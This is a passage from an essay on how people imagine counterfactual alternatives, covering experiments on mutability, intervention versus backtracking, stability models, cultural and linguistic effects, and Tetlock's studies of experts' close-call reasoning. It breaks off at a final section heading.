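People also tend to change actions more than failures to act. For example, if Lisa loses $1,000 after moving her shares to another company, and Jenny loses $1,000 after deciding not to move hers, people judge that Lisa feels worse. The pattern can reverse when people take a longer view. They expect someone who stayed at a disappointing college to feel more regret in the long run than someone who switched. Looking back on their own lives, they mostly regret things they failed to do, such as getting more education. But if they know what the missed option would have brought, as with an investment, they go back to changing the action.

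The order of events matters too, but its effect depends on whether one event caused the next. Suppose two players each toss a coin and win $1,000 apiece if the coins match. Alicia tosses heads, then Laura tosses tails, and both lose. People expect Laura to feel more guilt, although neither toss affected the other. When earlier events cause later ones, people tend to change the first event. If pedestrians delay Mary at a crossing, and the delay puts her in a traffic jam that makes her late for a sale, people imagine that she didn't have to wait at the crossing. The coin-toss pattern changes if a technical fault interrupts the game after the first player tosses heads. If the first player then gets tails on the restart and the second gets heads, people imagine the first player getting heads again.

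### Why these facts and not others

One explanation is that people change whatever was most likely to alter the outcome. Byrne finds this unconvincing, because people ignore the least likely events in a story. Nobody undoes the coincidence of the car and the truck meeting at the junction. Similarly, tourists who survived the 2004 tsunami did not tend to imagine happening to choose another resort, although ending up in that one was remarkably unlucky.

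*Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026) gives the current version of a different explanation, that a fact is easy to change if an alternative to it is already available. Lisa's story contains an alternative because her shares were in another company before she moved them, whereas Jenny's shares never moved. In the coin game, the restart supplies an alternative to the first toss. The envelope task mentions a second envelope but no pen and paper, so readers think of the second one.

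Earlier experiments had tested a prediction of this explanation about exceptional events. In one scenario, a gambler who normally makes medium bets makes a small one and does badly. Readers who also learn that a large bet would have paid off wish he had made that bet, another exception to his habit, rather than his normal one. The preference for normality therefore seems to be a special case of a preference for the most readily available alternative.

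The form of the question affects which alternative people imagine. In a 2025 experiment that Byrne describes, people imagined that a friend had failed the envelope task and was explaining why. When the explanation began "It wouldn't have happened if...", they mostly mentioned her choice of envelope. When it began "It happened because...", they mentioned things outside her control, such as the time limit or her weak mathematics, as often as her choice. Survey respondents could therefore focus on different facts about the same event depending on whether they are asked "What would have prevented this?" or "What caused this?".

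### How much the students agreed

In a 2026 review, Byrne writes that people all tend to create "very similar sorts of counterfactual alternatives to reality". We can use the figures for Mr. Jones to estimate roughly how often two individuals agree. For two randomly chosen students who read the route version, the chance that their first answers changed the same kind of fact is about one in three. For the time version it is about one in four, the same as if answers were split evenly among four kinds of fact.

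Answers in the experiment shifted reliably between the two versions, but agreement within each version was modest. In the 1981 figures, only about a quarter of the students who read the time version first imagined Mr. Jones leaving at his usual time, fewer than chose the amber light or the truck driver, although Byrne's 2016 review says that most people imagine this. Students could write more than one completion and the table counts only their first, so two students with different first answers may have thought of the same things. But a hypothetical question in a survey usually gets one answer, based on what the respondent thought of first.

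The experiment may also overstate agreement. The students were guessing what a grieving family would say, and Kahneman and Tversky said they were studying the "emotional script" for such situations. People can know that script and still think differently about their own lives.

Other evidence also suggests that healthy adults imagine similar alternatives. Psychologists have built a test from the alternatives that most people produce, and people with injuries to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, tend to give different answers. The test would probably not work if healthy adults' answers varied widely. But Byrne also reports consistent differences between individuals. People who daydream a lot or believe strongly in free will are more inclined to imagine alternatives. Self-esteem and mood affect whether someone imagines things going better or worse. When people with severe depression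 imagine alternatives to events in their lives, other people find those alternatives unreasonable.

### Where people look when they hear a counterfactual

An average can also hide groups of people doing quite different things. Orenes, García-Madruga and colleagues (2019), in *The Comprehension of Counterfactual Conditionals*, found a clear example by tracking the eyes of students in Tenerife. The students heard short stories in Spanish containing sentences such as "If there had been oranges, then there would have been pears". As they listened, they looked at four pictures on a screen: oranges and pears, oranges and pears crossed out, apples and strawberries, and apples and strawberries crossed out. The first picture matches the supposed situation. The second matches the facts the sentence implies, that there were no oranges and no pears.

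The researchers recorded where each student was looking every 50 milliseconds for four seconds after the word "oranges". In the first experiment, average attention to both relevant pictures rose within about two-thirds of a second and stayed up. This could mean that people keep the supposed situation and the actual facts in mind together, or that half the students looked only at one picture and half only at the other, so the researchers also examined each student separately.

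| Experiment | Supposed situation | Actual facts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, with an instruction to look at what the story meant | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Pictures, without that instruction | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Printed words, with the instruction | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 30 | 19 | 14 |

Only 14 of the 63 students followed the average pattern. Another 30 looked mainly at the supposed situation, as they did when they heard an ordinary sentence such as "If there are oranges, then there are pears". The remaining 19 looked mainly at the actual facts.

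Orenes and colleagues considered several explanations. Students might have understood the instruction differently, with some looking for what the sentence mentioned and others for what it implied. But the split also appeared in the second experiment, which had no such instruction. Some students may have lacked the working memory to consider two possibilities at once, or may have processed the sentence shallowly and looked at whatever matched its words. Others may rely more on a sentence's content than on its grammar to recognise it as a counterfactual. The experiments did not measure these things, so we can't determine from them which explanation is right.

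The students may also have differed less than where they looked would indicate, since people can think about things they aren't looking at. Orenes and colleagues accepted this and counted the 19 students who looked mainly at the actual facts as having understood both possibilities. Byrne, one of the researchers, maintains in her 2026 review that people represent both from the start. Part of her evidence is that people who are told that the machine would have stopped if Abi had pressed the button, and that it did not stop, readily conclude that she didn't press it. They conclude this less often when the first statement is simply "If Abi pressed the button the machine stopped". This is good evidence that counterfactuals make people more likely to consider the actual facts, but it doesn't rule out a large minority who don't.

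If the split extends to questions about people's own lives, it could affect their answers about Oslo. Ines might ask whether Oslo would have been better than her present life, while Tomas might picture only Oslo and ask whether it sounds pleasant. He could then say yes to a life he would rate below his own if he compared the two. The effect is probably smaller for questions like these, because Orenes and colleagues expected more people to consider both possibilities when they know the actual facts than when they have to infer them from a sentence about fruit.

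### The same change in different scenarios

Even people who change the same fact may not imagine the same scenario. A student who wrote "If only he had taken his usual route" could have pictured Mr. Jones arriving home to his wife as normal, or getting home late and annoyed after being held up in traffic. Either way, the answer counted as a change of route, because the experiment was designed to find out what people change, not what they think would have followed.

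In a study of moral judgement described in Byrne's 2026 review, people imagined extra facts that made objectionable actions seem more acceptable. Participants read about actions such as a plane passenger demanding that a stewardess move a Muslim passenger away from him, and rated their acceptability at about 5 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. They then completed the sentence "it would be morally acceptable if...". Some supposed that the Muslim passenger had been rude, so that religion had nothing to do with the request. Others supposed that he had been acting suspiciously and that the first passenger wanted to protect everyone else. When participants rated the actions again under the circumstances they had imagined, the ratings rose to about 45 to 50. Ratings also shifted sharply among participants who had only twenty seconds to read about an action and imagine an excuse for it, but not among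 those who only labelled the action, for example as "racism".

Byrne presents this as evidence that imagination can quickly change moral judgements. But the participants' values may not have changed, since their second rating was about a different situation. Someone can condemn religious prejudice throughout and still think it reasonable to move away from a rude neighbour. Participants were told to look for an excuse, so the study doesn't show how often people invent such details unprompted. It does show that people can invent them within seconds, and that the details can differ even when the prompt is the same.

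People therefore share tendencies in which facts they change, but those tendencies can lead to different scenarios in different lives. Ines's father fell ill only this spring, so his illness may still seem exceptional to her, and she may easily imagine him well when she thinks about Oslo. If he had been ill for ten years, the same tendency would probably lead her to imagine him still ill and turn the job down.

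## Whether people revise the causes or only the effects

Suppose a house catches fire, the alarm rings, and the family escapes. A neighbour later asks two friends whether the family would have been better off if the alarm had not rung. One friend imagines the same fire with a silent alarm and says no. The other thinks the alarm would have stayed silent only if nothing had been burning, so she imagines an ordinary night and says yes. Both want the family to be safe, but they disagree because the first changed only the effects of the alarm, while the second also changed its cause, the fire.

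### Two ways to imagine a silent alarm

In an intervention, a person supposes that something outside the situation changes an event, so the event's causes stay as they were and only its effects change. In backtracking, the person revises the causes as well. Lewis's similarity ranking mostly favours intervention, because it keeps history as it was until just before the supposed event.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined an exact procedure for intervention. It starts from a causal model, which specifies which events cause which others and by what rule. All the uncertainty in the model lies in background factors, hidden conditions that together determine every outcome. The alarm model has two background factors, whether a fire starts (prior probability 0.1) and whether the alarm works (prior probability 0.9). The alarm rings when, and only when, there is a fire and the alarm works, so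 it rings in 90% of fires.

There was a fire and the alarm rang. If the alarm had not rung, would there have been a fire? Pearl's procedure has three steps:

1. Update on the facts. The alarm rang, so a fire started and the alarm was in working order. Both background factors are now certain.
2. Change the variable. Set the alarm to silent and cut the link from the fire to the alarm, so that the silence no longer carries any information about its causes.
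3. Predict. Work out everything else from the background factors in step 1. One of them is that a fire started, so there would still have been a fire.

The answer is yes, with certainty.

Someone who backtracks leaves the link in place and asks what could have kept the alarm silent. The simplest version discards what actually happened and uses only the prior chances. There is a 0.9 chance of no fire, and a 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 chance of a fire with a faulty alarm. The alarm is therefore silent with probability 0.91, and the chance of a fire given silence is

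0.01 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 1%.

So two people who agree on every fact and every probability can still give different answers, one 100% and the other 1%. The 1% answer would be right for someone who walks into a house, hears no alarm and wonders whether the house is on fire.

Backtracking can change what people expect to follow from a hypothetical, so it can matter even in surveys, which seldom ask about causes. In *Back on track*, Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado (2013) adapt Pearl's firing squad example. Anne blows a whistle, Bob and Chuck both shoot, and Dan dies. Bob and Chuck always obey the whistle and never miss, and either shot alone would have killed Dan. The question is whether Dan would have survived if Bob had not shot.

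Under Pearl's procedure, Anne still whistles and Chuck still shoots, so Dan dies anyway. The philosopher Eric Hiddleston proposed a rival theory, in which people imagine the smallest change that breaks none of the causal laws. Bob always shoots when Anne whistles, so if he did not shoot, she did not whistle. Chuck then has no signal either, so Dan lives.

The same thing can happen with the Oslo job. If Tomas intervenes, he imagines getting the offer as he is now, without any Norwegian. If he backtracks, he may imagine having learned the language first, and so picture a much less lonely life there.

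### What people say about simple machines

Early experiments favoured Pearl. *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning* (Sloman and Lagnado, 2002) began testing his framework as an account of how people reason. In an experiment Sloman and Lagnado published in 2005, participants read that A causes B and C, that B and C each cause D, and that D had definitely occurred. The firing squad example has the same causal structure. If B had not occurred, 80% said, D would still have occurred, and 79% said the same of A. When the researchers described the events more concretely, the figures were 78% and 81%. About four in five participants therefore kept the cause, A, as it was.

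In Lance Rips's experiments with machines whose components start one another, by contrast, people's judgements about the causes depended on how common the causes were, how they combined and how reliably they worked. *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning* (Lucas and Kemp, 2015) describes the designs. In one experiment, components A and B made C run either "usually" or "always", and C needed either both of them or just one. In another, Rips gave A and B a 95% or a 5% chance of running. On Pearl's procedure none of these factors should matter, because the causes keep their actual states. *Two causal theories of counterfactual conditionals* (Rips, 2010) reports that neither Pearl's theory nor Hiddleston's correctly predicted the answers to backtracking questions.

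Rips and Brian Edwards then described machines with the same layout as the firing squad. They asked some people what would have happened if component B "had not operated", and others what would have happened if it "had failed". People backtracked less after "failed", a word that suggests a fault inside B itself. They also backtracked less when components only usually started one another, presumably because B could then have stayed off while A was running. When the machine was fully reliable and D needed only one of B and C, almost everyone in the "not operated" group said that D would not have run. Most of Sloman and Lagnado's participants had said the opposite about the same causal structure.

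### The order of the questions

Gerstenberg and colleagues noticed a difference in procedure that might explain this. Sloman and Lagnado had always asked about the effect, D, before the cause, A. Rips and Edwards had let people answer in any order, and people mostly worked from left to right, so they answered about A first.

Gerstenberg and colleagues first repeated the Rips and Edwards study online with 40 people, who each answered 72 questions about eight machines. The average answers had a correlation of 0.92 with the earlier ones. When D needed both B and C, and people supposed that B had not operated, 24 of the 40 backtracked and 8 followed Pearl's procedure.

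They then recruited 320 people and controlled the order of the questions. Each person saw one machine and answered three questions about it, and the computer locked each answer before showing the next question. Half were asked about the cause first and half about the effect first. The table below combines four versions of the machine, including some in which everything was actually off and people supposed that B had been on.

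| Order of questions | All answers fit backtracking | All answers fit intervention | Answers fit neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause first | 36 | 42 | 82 |
| Effect first | 15 | 68 | 77 |

Among people whose answers fit one of the two theories, 46% backtracked when they considered the cause first, compared with 18% when they considered the effect first. The order also changed predictions about the effect. For the running machine that needed only one of B and C, the researchers scored "D would have operated" as 1, "might have" as 0 and "would not have" as −1. The average was 0.5 for people who started with the effect and 0 for people who started with the cause.

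But order did not determine the answer. Of the 40 people who saw that machine and started with the cause, 8 backtracked throughout and 12 intervened throughout. They read the same words in the same order about a machine with four parts and no history, and nothing in the task gave them a reason to prefer one answer. This is some of the cleanest evidence that people can imagine different situations from the same description.

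About half of the participants gave answers that fit neither theory. Gerstenberg and colleagues think this is because people who hear the supposition consider one part at a time rather than working through the whole system. Someone who starts with D may say that it would still have run, which commits her to saying that C would have run. But A normally starts both B and C, and B is off, so when she reaches A she can say either that A ran and B was faulty, or that A did not run and C somehow started on its own. On average, answers about A were the least definite of the three.

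If this is right, many people had not imagined a complete scenario when they gave their first answer, and later questions made them fill in more of it. This is a problem for researchers who use follow-up questions to find out what somebody imagined. If a researcher asks Tomas why the firm would have offered him the post, he may start to backtrack when he had not done so before. It would be safer to record his answer about wanting the job before asking about the offer, but he may then adjust his account of the offer to fit that answer.

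Lucas and Kemp instead explain the order effect by people's expectation that a question will be relevant. If someone's first question is "If B had been absent, would A have been present?", reading B's absence as an intervention would make the question pointless, because changing B from outside cannot affect A. Listeners may therefore choose the reading on which B's absence is evidence about A. After a question about one of B's effects, the intervention reading makes more sense, because it contrasts what B affects with what it doesn't. On this account, people are working out what the questioner means, and a clearer question should make their answers more alike. On Gerstenberg and colleagues' account, people may understand the question and still stop at different points in working out the consequences.

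The existing experiments do not show which of these explanations is right. A more recent computational study, *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning* (2026), compared several versions of a model with earlier results. The version that fitted best both backtracks and produces systematic order effects. This suggests that a good theory needs both features, but a good fit to earlier data does not show why the order matters.

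The machines were also abstract, and Gerstenberg and colleagues found different amounts of backtracking in their two experiments. They speculate that seeing many machines, some reliable and some not, encouraged people in the first experiment to think about each system as a whole. A survey respondent who answers one question about Oslo is more like a participant in the second experiment.

People seem to intervene readily when they imagine an object removed. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) describes experiments with animated billiard balls. Some participants judged whether ball B would have missed a gate if ball A had not been present, and others judged whether ball A caused ball B to go through. The two groups' average judgments correlated at 0.96 across 18 clips. In an eye-tracking study, about a quarter of the eye movements of people answering such questions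 ended near the path B would have taken without A, compared with 8% for people who only judged where B actually went. Gerstenberg proposes that people delete ball A from a mental model and keep everything else the same. But the clips showed no cause of ball A's presence that participants could have revised, so they do not test whether people prefer intervention when backtracking is possible.

### A model with one dial

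Lucas and Kemp's own model covers both ways of reasoning. It uses Pearl's causal models but does not require every background factor to keep its actual value in the imagined case. Each factor keeps its value with probability s, which they call stability. Otherwise, with probability 1 − s, it takes a fresh value drawn according to its prior chance. If a factor was actually true and its prior chance is p, the chance that it is true in the imagined case is

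s + (1 − s) × p.

Let s be 0.5 in the alarm example. A fire starts in the imagined case with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the alarm works with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The answer then depends on how a person treats the silent alarm. If she treats it as an intervention, the silence is not evidence about the fire, so the chance of a fire stays at 55%.

If she treats it as an observation, as though she had looked and found the alarm silent, she has to compare the possible explanations. A fire with a faulty alarm has probability 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.0275, and no fire has probability 0.45. The chance of a fire is then 0.0275 ÷ 0.4775, or about 6%. Other values of s give these answers:

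| Stability, s | Chance of a fire, silence as an intervention | Chance of a fire, silence as an observation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 6% |
| 0.75 | 78% | 8% |
| Just below 1 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 10% |

If we treat the silence as an intervention, the answer moves from the prior chance of a fire to Pearl's certainty as s rises. If we treat it as an observation, the answer starts at the 1% from the simplest kind of backtracking and never exceeds 10%. In this example, that choice matters much more than the exact value of s, unless s is very low.

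The results differ when the cause is frequent. In Lucas and Kemp's version, cooking bacon sets off a smoke alarm, and somebody cooks bacon on 90% of days. With s at 0.5, the chance that somebody would still have cooked bacon if the alarm had been silent is 95% when the silence is treated as an intervention and 49% when it is treated as an observation. Bacon is so common that a faulty alarm is about as likely an explanation for the silence as a morning without bacon.

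Lucas and Kemp tested the model with stories about hormones in mice. They recruited 111 people for the counterfactual questions and kept the 64 who answered every check question correctly. In one story, hormone A causes B and B causes C, and a particular mouse has all three. Each participant answered two kinds of questions about the mouse. For some, they had to suppose they had observed that B was absent, and for others, that the mouse had eaten a special food that stops B from forming. They more often said A would still be present when the food explained B's absence.

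After the supposed observation, their average answers about A did not differ significantly from those of people who had never learned which hormones the mouse actually had. On average, then, they seem to have given the actual facts little weight. Lucas and Kemp treated a plain "if A had been absent", with no mention of food or observation, as an observation, because people typically backtracked in response to it.

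Lucas and Kemp's model fitted the answers best with a stability of 0.53. Across the six experiments, its predictions correlated with people's average answers at 0.95, compared with 0.21 for Pearl's procedure and 0.70 for a theory based on Hiddleston's. Pearl's procedure is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it gives extreme answers, while participants' answers are noisy. But even when Lucas and Kemp added random guessing to Pearl's procedure, its errors were more than twice as large as their model's.

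The value of 0.53 should not be taken as a measurement of how much of reality people keep. In the simplest experiment, a mouse has two unrelated hormones, each found in about 10% of mice, and participants judged whether one would still have been present if the other had been absent. People who supposed an intervention put the chance at 72% on average. People who had never learned that the mouse had the second hormone put it at 46%, although the story implied about 10%. The researchers converted "not at all confident" into a probability of 50%, so uncertain participants pulled every average towards the middle. The difference between the two groups shows that the actual facts influenced people, but the averages probably make their answers look more like a compromise than they were.

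### Whether an average hides two kinds of people

An intermediate average could also arise if half the participants kept all the facts and half discarded them. Lucas and Kemp designed an experiment to test this. In almost all mice, hormone B is present if A is present and absent if A is absent, and C follows B in the same way. In one mouse, A and B are absent but C is present, so B has followed A as usual but C has not followed B. Would A and C have been present if someone had observed B to be present?

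Someone who follows Pearl's procedure says A and C would both have been absent, since A does not change and C is still the opposite of B. Someone who discards the facts thinks C is more likely than A to be present, because C usually follows B and A is an uncommon hormone. Any mixture of these two groups would therefore rate C at least as likely as A.

Lucas and Kemp's model predicts the reverse. It tends to preserve both the normal link between A and B and the exceptional link between B and C. With s at 0.53, the model puts the chance that A is present at roughly 73% and the chance that C is present at roughly 42%. Participants also rated A as more likely than C. Some of them must therefore combine the facts with their general knowledge, rather than everyone using only one or the other. The model also predicted more than half of the participants better than any rival did.

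That result leaves open how much individuals differ, because Lucas and Kemp gave everybody the same stability. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, estimated stability separately for each person. They taught 47 New York University students that, among four hormones, A usually causes B, and B and C each usually cause D. The students had to answer eleven questions about these relationships correctly before continuing. Each then made 56 judgements, some about mice in general and others about what would have been true of five particular mice. All the counterfactual questions described observations, for example "if hormone B had been observed to be absent instead of present".

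Rehder and colleagues also wanted to know how people could carry out such calculations. Lucas and Kemp's formula describes the answer people reach but not the mental steps that lead to it. In Rehder and colleagues' new model, the Exogenous Sampler, a person first infers the background factors from what actually happened. She then makes a series of small random changes to those factors, favouring likely values, and uses the possibilities she ends up with to answer. The imagined world stays close to the actual one if she makes only a few changes, but after a great many it no longer depends on what actually happened.

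The new model fitted the answers almost exactly as well as Lucas and Kemp's. One of these two models best described about 70% of the students. Another 10% were best described by a model that samples complete states of the hormones without using background factors. The remaining 21% were best described by a model that ignores the actual facts. These students judged what would have been true of a mouse whose hormones they knew much as they judged an unfamiliar mouse.

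Stability varied widely even among the other students. Most combined the facts with general knowledge, but a few kept nearly everything as it was. The median stability was 0.26, about half Lucas and Kemp's value.

A difference like this could matter in the Oslo example. Suppose a man the age of Ines's father has a 10% chance of being seriously ill in a given year, and her father's health doesn't depend on the job offer. Ines would imagine him ill with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 91% if stability were 0.9, and 19% if it were 0.1. Lucas and Kemp note that stability could also differ between facts, which would let the model include findings about mutability. For example, Ines might keep her own job and her children fixed while freely imagining her father well.

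Some of the variation between students may be noise. The two best models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.95 with average counterfactual judgements, but their average correlation with individual students' judgements was 0.64. The students also took part only once, so nobody knows whether someone who keeps most facts in a task about hormones would do the same another day, or when thinking about her own life. Testing the sampling model's predictions about response times and time pressure could tell us more. If the model is correct, people who have to answer quickly should stay closer to the actual facts, but Rehder and colleagues did not test this.

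### Newcomb's problem and the dispute between Byrnes and Leong

In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it forecast that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it forecast that you would take both. You know this rule but not the forecast.

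Causal decision theory treats your choice as an intervention that leaves the forecast and the contents of the closed box unchanged, so it recommends taking both boxes to get the extra $1,000 in the open one. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because it has you suppose that your decision procedure gives a different result everywhere it occurs, including in the predictor's earlier model of you. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, and people who take both receive $11,000.

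In their online exchange about counterfactuals, Steven Byrnes claimed that everyone with a typical human brain uses the same general kind of counterfactual reasoning when thinking about this problem. Chris Leong found that confusing because causal decision theorists only project forwards from a choice, while functional decision theorists can also project backwards in time. These seemed to him very different kinds of counterfactual.

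Byrnes and Leong were partly talking about different things. Byrnes meant the mental machinery that produces counterfactuals, which he considers the same as the machinery of imagination. He accepted that people can build many different mental models with it. Leong agreed that counterfactual reasoning depends on certain brain structures, but said that the same is true of logic, and that a small child's logic is nothing like a logic professor's. He wanted to study how people reason mainly as a first step towards working out how to reason well.

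Byrnes doubted that a general theory of counterfactuals would help with that. If somebody claims that a flat, disk-shaped Earth would have the north pole at its centre, he thought, the mistake is in their beliefs about the world, not in the claim's structure as a counterfactual. For the same reason, he thought people should settle which counterfactuals to use for decisions by arguing about decision theory.

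The experiments give Byrnes's claim some support. Lucas and Kemp's participants changed how they reasoned when the story mentioned a special food, so the same person can evidently both intervene and backtrack. One model with a single adjustable number also reproduces both patterns fairly well. But its fit does not show that people have one mental mechanism, and Rehder and colleagues found that very different calculations can produce almost identical answers.

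Leong is right that people can reach opposite conclusions by holding different things fixed, and the machine experiments show that this happens well outside decision theory. But the order of the questions changed how many people backtracked, so the experiments do not show that people come in two types. A committed causal decision theorist would presumably give the same answer whichever question came first.

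Functional decision theory also differs from the backtracking that psychologists have studied, because it still changes one thing from outside, the result of the decision procedure, and treats the earlier forecast as one of the consequences. Two theorists could therefore both follow Pearl's three steps and disagree only about which variable the choice changes and what depends on it. That would fit Byrnes's view of how they reason and Leong's view of what they imagine. None of these experiments used Newcomb's problem. Researchers could run a more direct test by having people make the choice, asking them what the closed box would have contained if they had chosen differently, and checking whether their answers change with the order of the questions.

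## How language, prior theory and political loyalty affect the scenario

Random differences in what people imagine mostly cancel out in the average of a large survey, but not if one group tends to imagine something different from another. Suppose 60% of the firm's Danish-speaking staff say they would have wanted the job in Oslo, compared with 30% of its Portuguese-speaking staff. Danish is close to Norwegian, so the Danish speakers may have pictured themselves chatting to their new colleagues. A researcher who overlooked this might conclude that they are more adventurous.

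Researchers have proposed three sources of group differences like these: the language people speak, their theories about how the world works, and their political loyalties. The evidence is weak for language and better for theories and loyalties, but it is often hard to tell whether people imagine what they honestly expect or what suits them.

### Bloom, Au and the Chinese counterfactual

The psychologist Alfred Bloom argued in *The Linguistic Shaping of Thought* (1981) that the Chinese language makes its speakers less inclined to reason counterfactually. English verb forms signal a counterfactual, so a listener who hears "If he had read the letter, he would have left" can infer that he probably didn't read it. Chinese verbs don't change form in this way, so listeners rely on context and on other cues, such as a phrase meaning roughly "if it were not that".

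Bloom became interested in this while questioning people in Hong Kong about politics. He asked how they would react if the government passed a law requiring residents born elsewhere to report their activities to the police every week. Some answered that the government had not passed such a law, or never would. Bloom took these answers as a sign that the question was unnatural in Chinese, but people in a colony might have had other reasons not to tell a stranger how they would react to a new police measure.

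Bloom then wrote a story about Bier, a European philosopher who could not read Chinese. The story describes what Bier would have discovered and written if he had been able to read it. Bloom asked readers what Bier contributed. The correct answer is that Bier made none of these contributions. Nearly all of the American readers answered correctly, but far fewer of the Chinese-speaking readers did.

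Terry Au, a psychologist who spoke both languages, thought the problem lay in Bloom's Chinese text. In a 1983 article she reported that Chinese speakers had little trouble with a new story she wrote, or with Bloom's story once she had put it into more idiomatic Chinese. American students did worse when they read Bloom's story in awkward English. Bloom replied that Au's new story was easier than his, and that many of her participants had learned English and so might have learned its way of marking counterfactuals. Liu (1985) then tested schoolchildren in Taiwan who knew very little English. How well they did depended on their age, the content of the story and how it was presented, which is evidence against a general obstacle in the language.

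This evidence refutes Bloom's strong claim. A weaker claim may still be true, that a badly written text is easier to misread in a language that does not mark counterfactuals in the verb. This matters to anyone who translates a survey, because the effects of a clumsy translation can be mistaken for a cultural difference.

The dispute is also less relevant to Ines and Tomas than it first seems. Bloom's readers mistook a supposed event for a real one. Ines and Tomas both know that neither of them got the job in Oslo, but they disagree about what getting it would have been like. Two groups could both recognise every counterfactual they read and still fill in the details differently.

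### A comparison with Japan

Pfeifer and Yama (2017), in *Counterfactuals, indicative conditionals, and negation under uncertainty*, looked for cultural differences in a more abstract task. Earlier researchers had claimed that Westerners tend to reason by rules, while East Asians reason more intuitively and are more willing to accept that both sides of a contradiction have some truth. Japanese also places negation differently in a sentence, which might affect how people reason about negation.

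Pfeifer and Yama gave 63 students at Osaka City University booklets in Japanese about Hanako, who inspects toy blocks in a factory. Each block is a cube, a cylinder or a pyramid, and is red, blue or green. In one task, Hanako is quite sure that a block is a cube, and quite sure that if it is a cube, it is red. The students decided whether she could infer how sure to be that the block is red and, if so, whether that conclusion holds. About half the students read ordinary conditionals ("if the block is a cube") and the rest read counterfactuals ("if the block were a cube").

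The table shows how many students gave the answer predicted by a theory based on conditional probability. The Western figures come from earlier studies.

| Sentence or inference | Predicted answer | Japanese students | Western participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is not the case that if the block is not a cube, it is a cube | Holds | 65% | 73% |
| It is not the case that if the block is a cube, it is not a cube | Holds | 76% | 75% |
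| It is not the case that if the block is a cube, it is a cube | Does not hold | 63% | 80% |
| Every S is P, so if it is an S, it is P | Holds | 89% | 73% |
| Every S is P, so if it is an S, it is not P | Does not hold | 69% | 88% |
| It is a cube, and if it is a cube, it is red, so it is red | Holds | 54% | 68% |
| It is a cube, and if it is a cube, it is red, so it is not red | Does not hold | 52% | 63% |
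| It is not a cube, so if it is a cube, it is red | Cannot tell | 83% | 87% |

The predicted answer was the most common one among the Japanese students in all eight tasks. Like Western participants, they also answered much the same way whether they read ordinary conditionals or counterfactuals. Pfeifer and Yama concluded that their data are evidence against a cultural difference.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Pfeifer and Yama tested for differences between the four versions of the booklet, but only about 16 students received each version, so only a large difference would have shown up. They did not test the Japanese figures against the Western ones, although some differ by 14 to 19 percentage points. In a sample of 63, chance can easily move a percentage near 50% by about 12 points, so a few of these gaps may be real. But the gaps don't all go in the same direction,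 and Pfeifer and Yama suggested that their tasks may have been too unlike those in which other researchers had found differences.

The last row of the table bears most directly on Bloom's idea. The students learned that a block was not a cube and then considered what would be true if it were. None of the 63 said the conclusion held, and 83% said that Hanako could not tell. They evidently had no great difficulty supposing something they had just read was false. But the result is for Japanese, not Chinese, so it can't settle the older dispute.

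Pfeifer and Yama also suggest that when people judge a counterfactual, their confidence that C would be true if A were true equals the probability of C given A. The fact that A is false makes no difference. For the silent fire alarm, this would give a 1% chance of a fire, the same answer as the simplest kind of backtracking. But the toy-block tasks involve no causes and effects, so they cannot show whether students in Osaka backtrack more or less than students elsewhere.

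They also cannot show whether people in different cultures fill in a scenario differently, because a block with a shape and a colour leaves almost nothing to fill in. Culture could easily matter more when a question gives less detail. *Thinking about possibilities*, the introduction to a 2022 journal issue, notes that cultures vary in which events people consider possible at all, especially events with supernatural causes. If asked what would have happened if a sick relative had stayed at home, someone who believes in healing by prayer may picture a recovery that her doctor would never consider. They would imagine different situations mainly because of their different beliefs about illness, rather than their grammar or style of reasoning.

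### Experts and near misses

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied differences in belief among professional observers of world politics by asking them about close-call counterfactuals, which are claims that history very nearly took a different course. One such claim is that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have ended in nuclear war if President Kennedy had listened to his more aggressive advisers.

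Such a claim is awkward for an expert who has already explained the peaceful outcome by a covering law, a general rule under which that outcome was likely. One such rule is that states with nuclear weapons avoid war with each other because both would lose. If this is true, the crisis was always likely to end peacefully, and war was never close.

In a 1998 article, Tetlock describes two ways experts protect their theories. They reject close calls that would undermine a favoured explanation of the past (the "I was not almost wrong" defence), and they accept close calls that rescue a failed forecast (the "I was almost right" defence). For instance, someone who had predicted that Quebec would leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, which the side that wanted to stay won by little more than one percentage point.

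Both defences were more common among experts with a high need for closure, a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. Psychologists measure it with a questionnaire that asks people how far they agree with statements about, for example, disliking uncertain situations. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found a similar pattern in historical reasoning. Experts who were strongly committed to a covering law and preferred their explanations settled were more likely to reject close calls about outcomes they had already explained.

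These are scenario differences. Two experts can fear nuclear war equally and still disagree about an American air strike on Cuba, because one imagines the Soviet Union backing down and the other imagines it retaliating.

It is less clear that the experts were biased. If an expert has good evidence that nuclear deterrence works, she should think war was unlikely in 1962, which amounts to denying that it was close. The "almost right" defence can also be reasonable. The Quebec vote was so narrow that a forecaster who gave the province an 80% chance of leaving Canada is not making much of a mistake if she still thinks it could have left.

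It looks more suspicious if one person insists that history could hardly have gone otherwise when it supports her theory, and that almost anything might have happened when it does not. But a consistent theory could imply both, since it may make one event likely and another unlikely. The results for need for closure are harder to explain away, because liking definite answers is not evidence about Cuba. But experts who like definite answers may also be more confident in their theories, which would give them more reason, given what they believe, to reject close calls.

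Tetlock came closer to separating the two in a 1999 article, in which he told experts about imaginary discoveries in historical archives and varied what the discoveries showed. Experts found ways to discount the findings that conflicted with their views. The evidence was equally good in each case, so its quality could not explain the difference. But some extra scepticism towards a surprising finding is reasonable, and the experiment does not show how much is reasonable.

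### What happens when experts imagine the alternatives in detail

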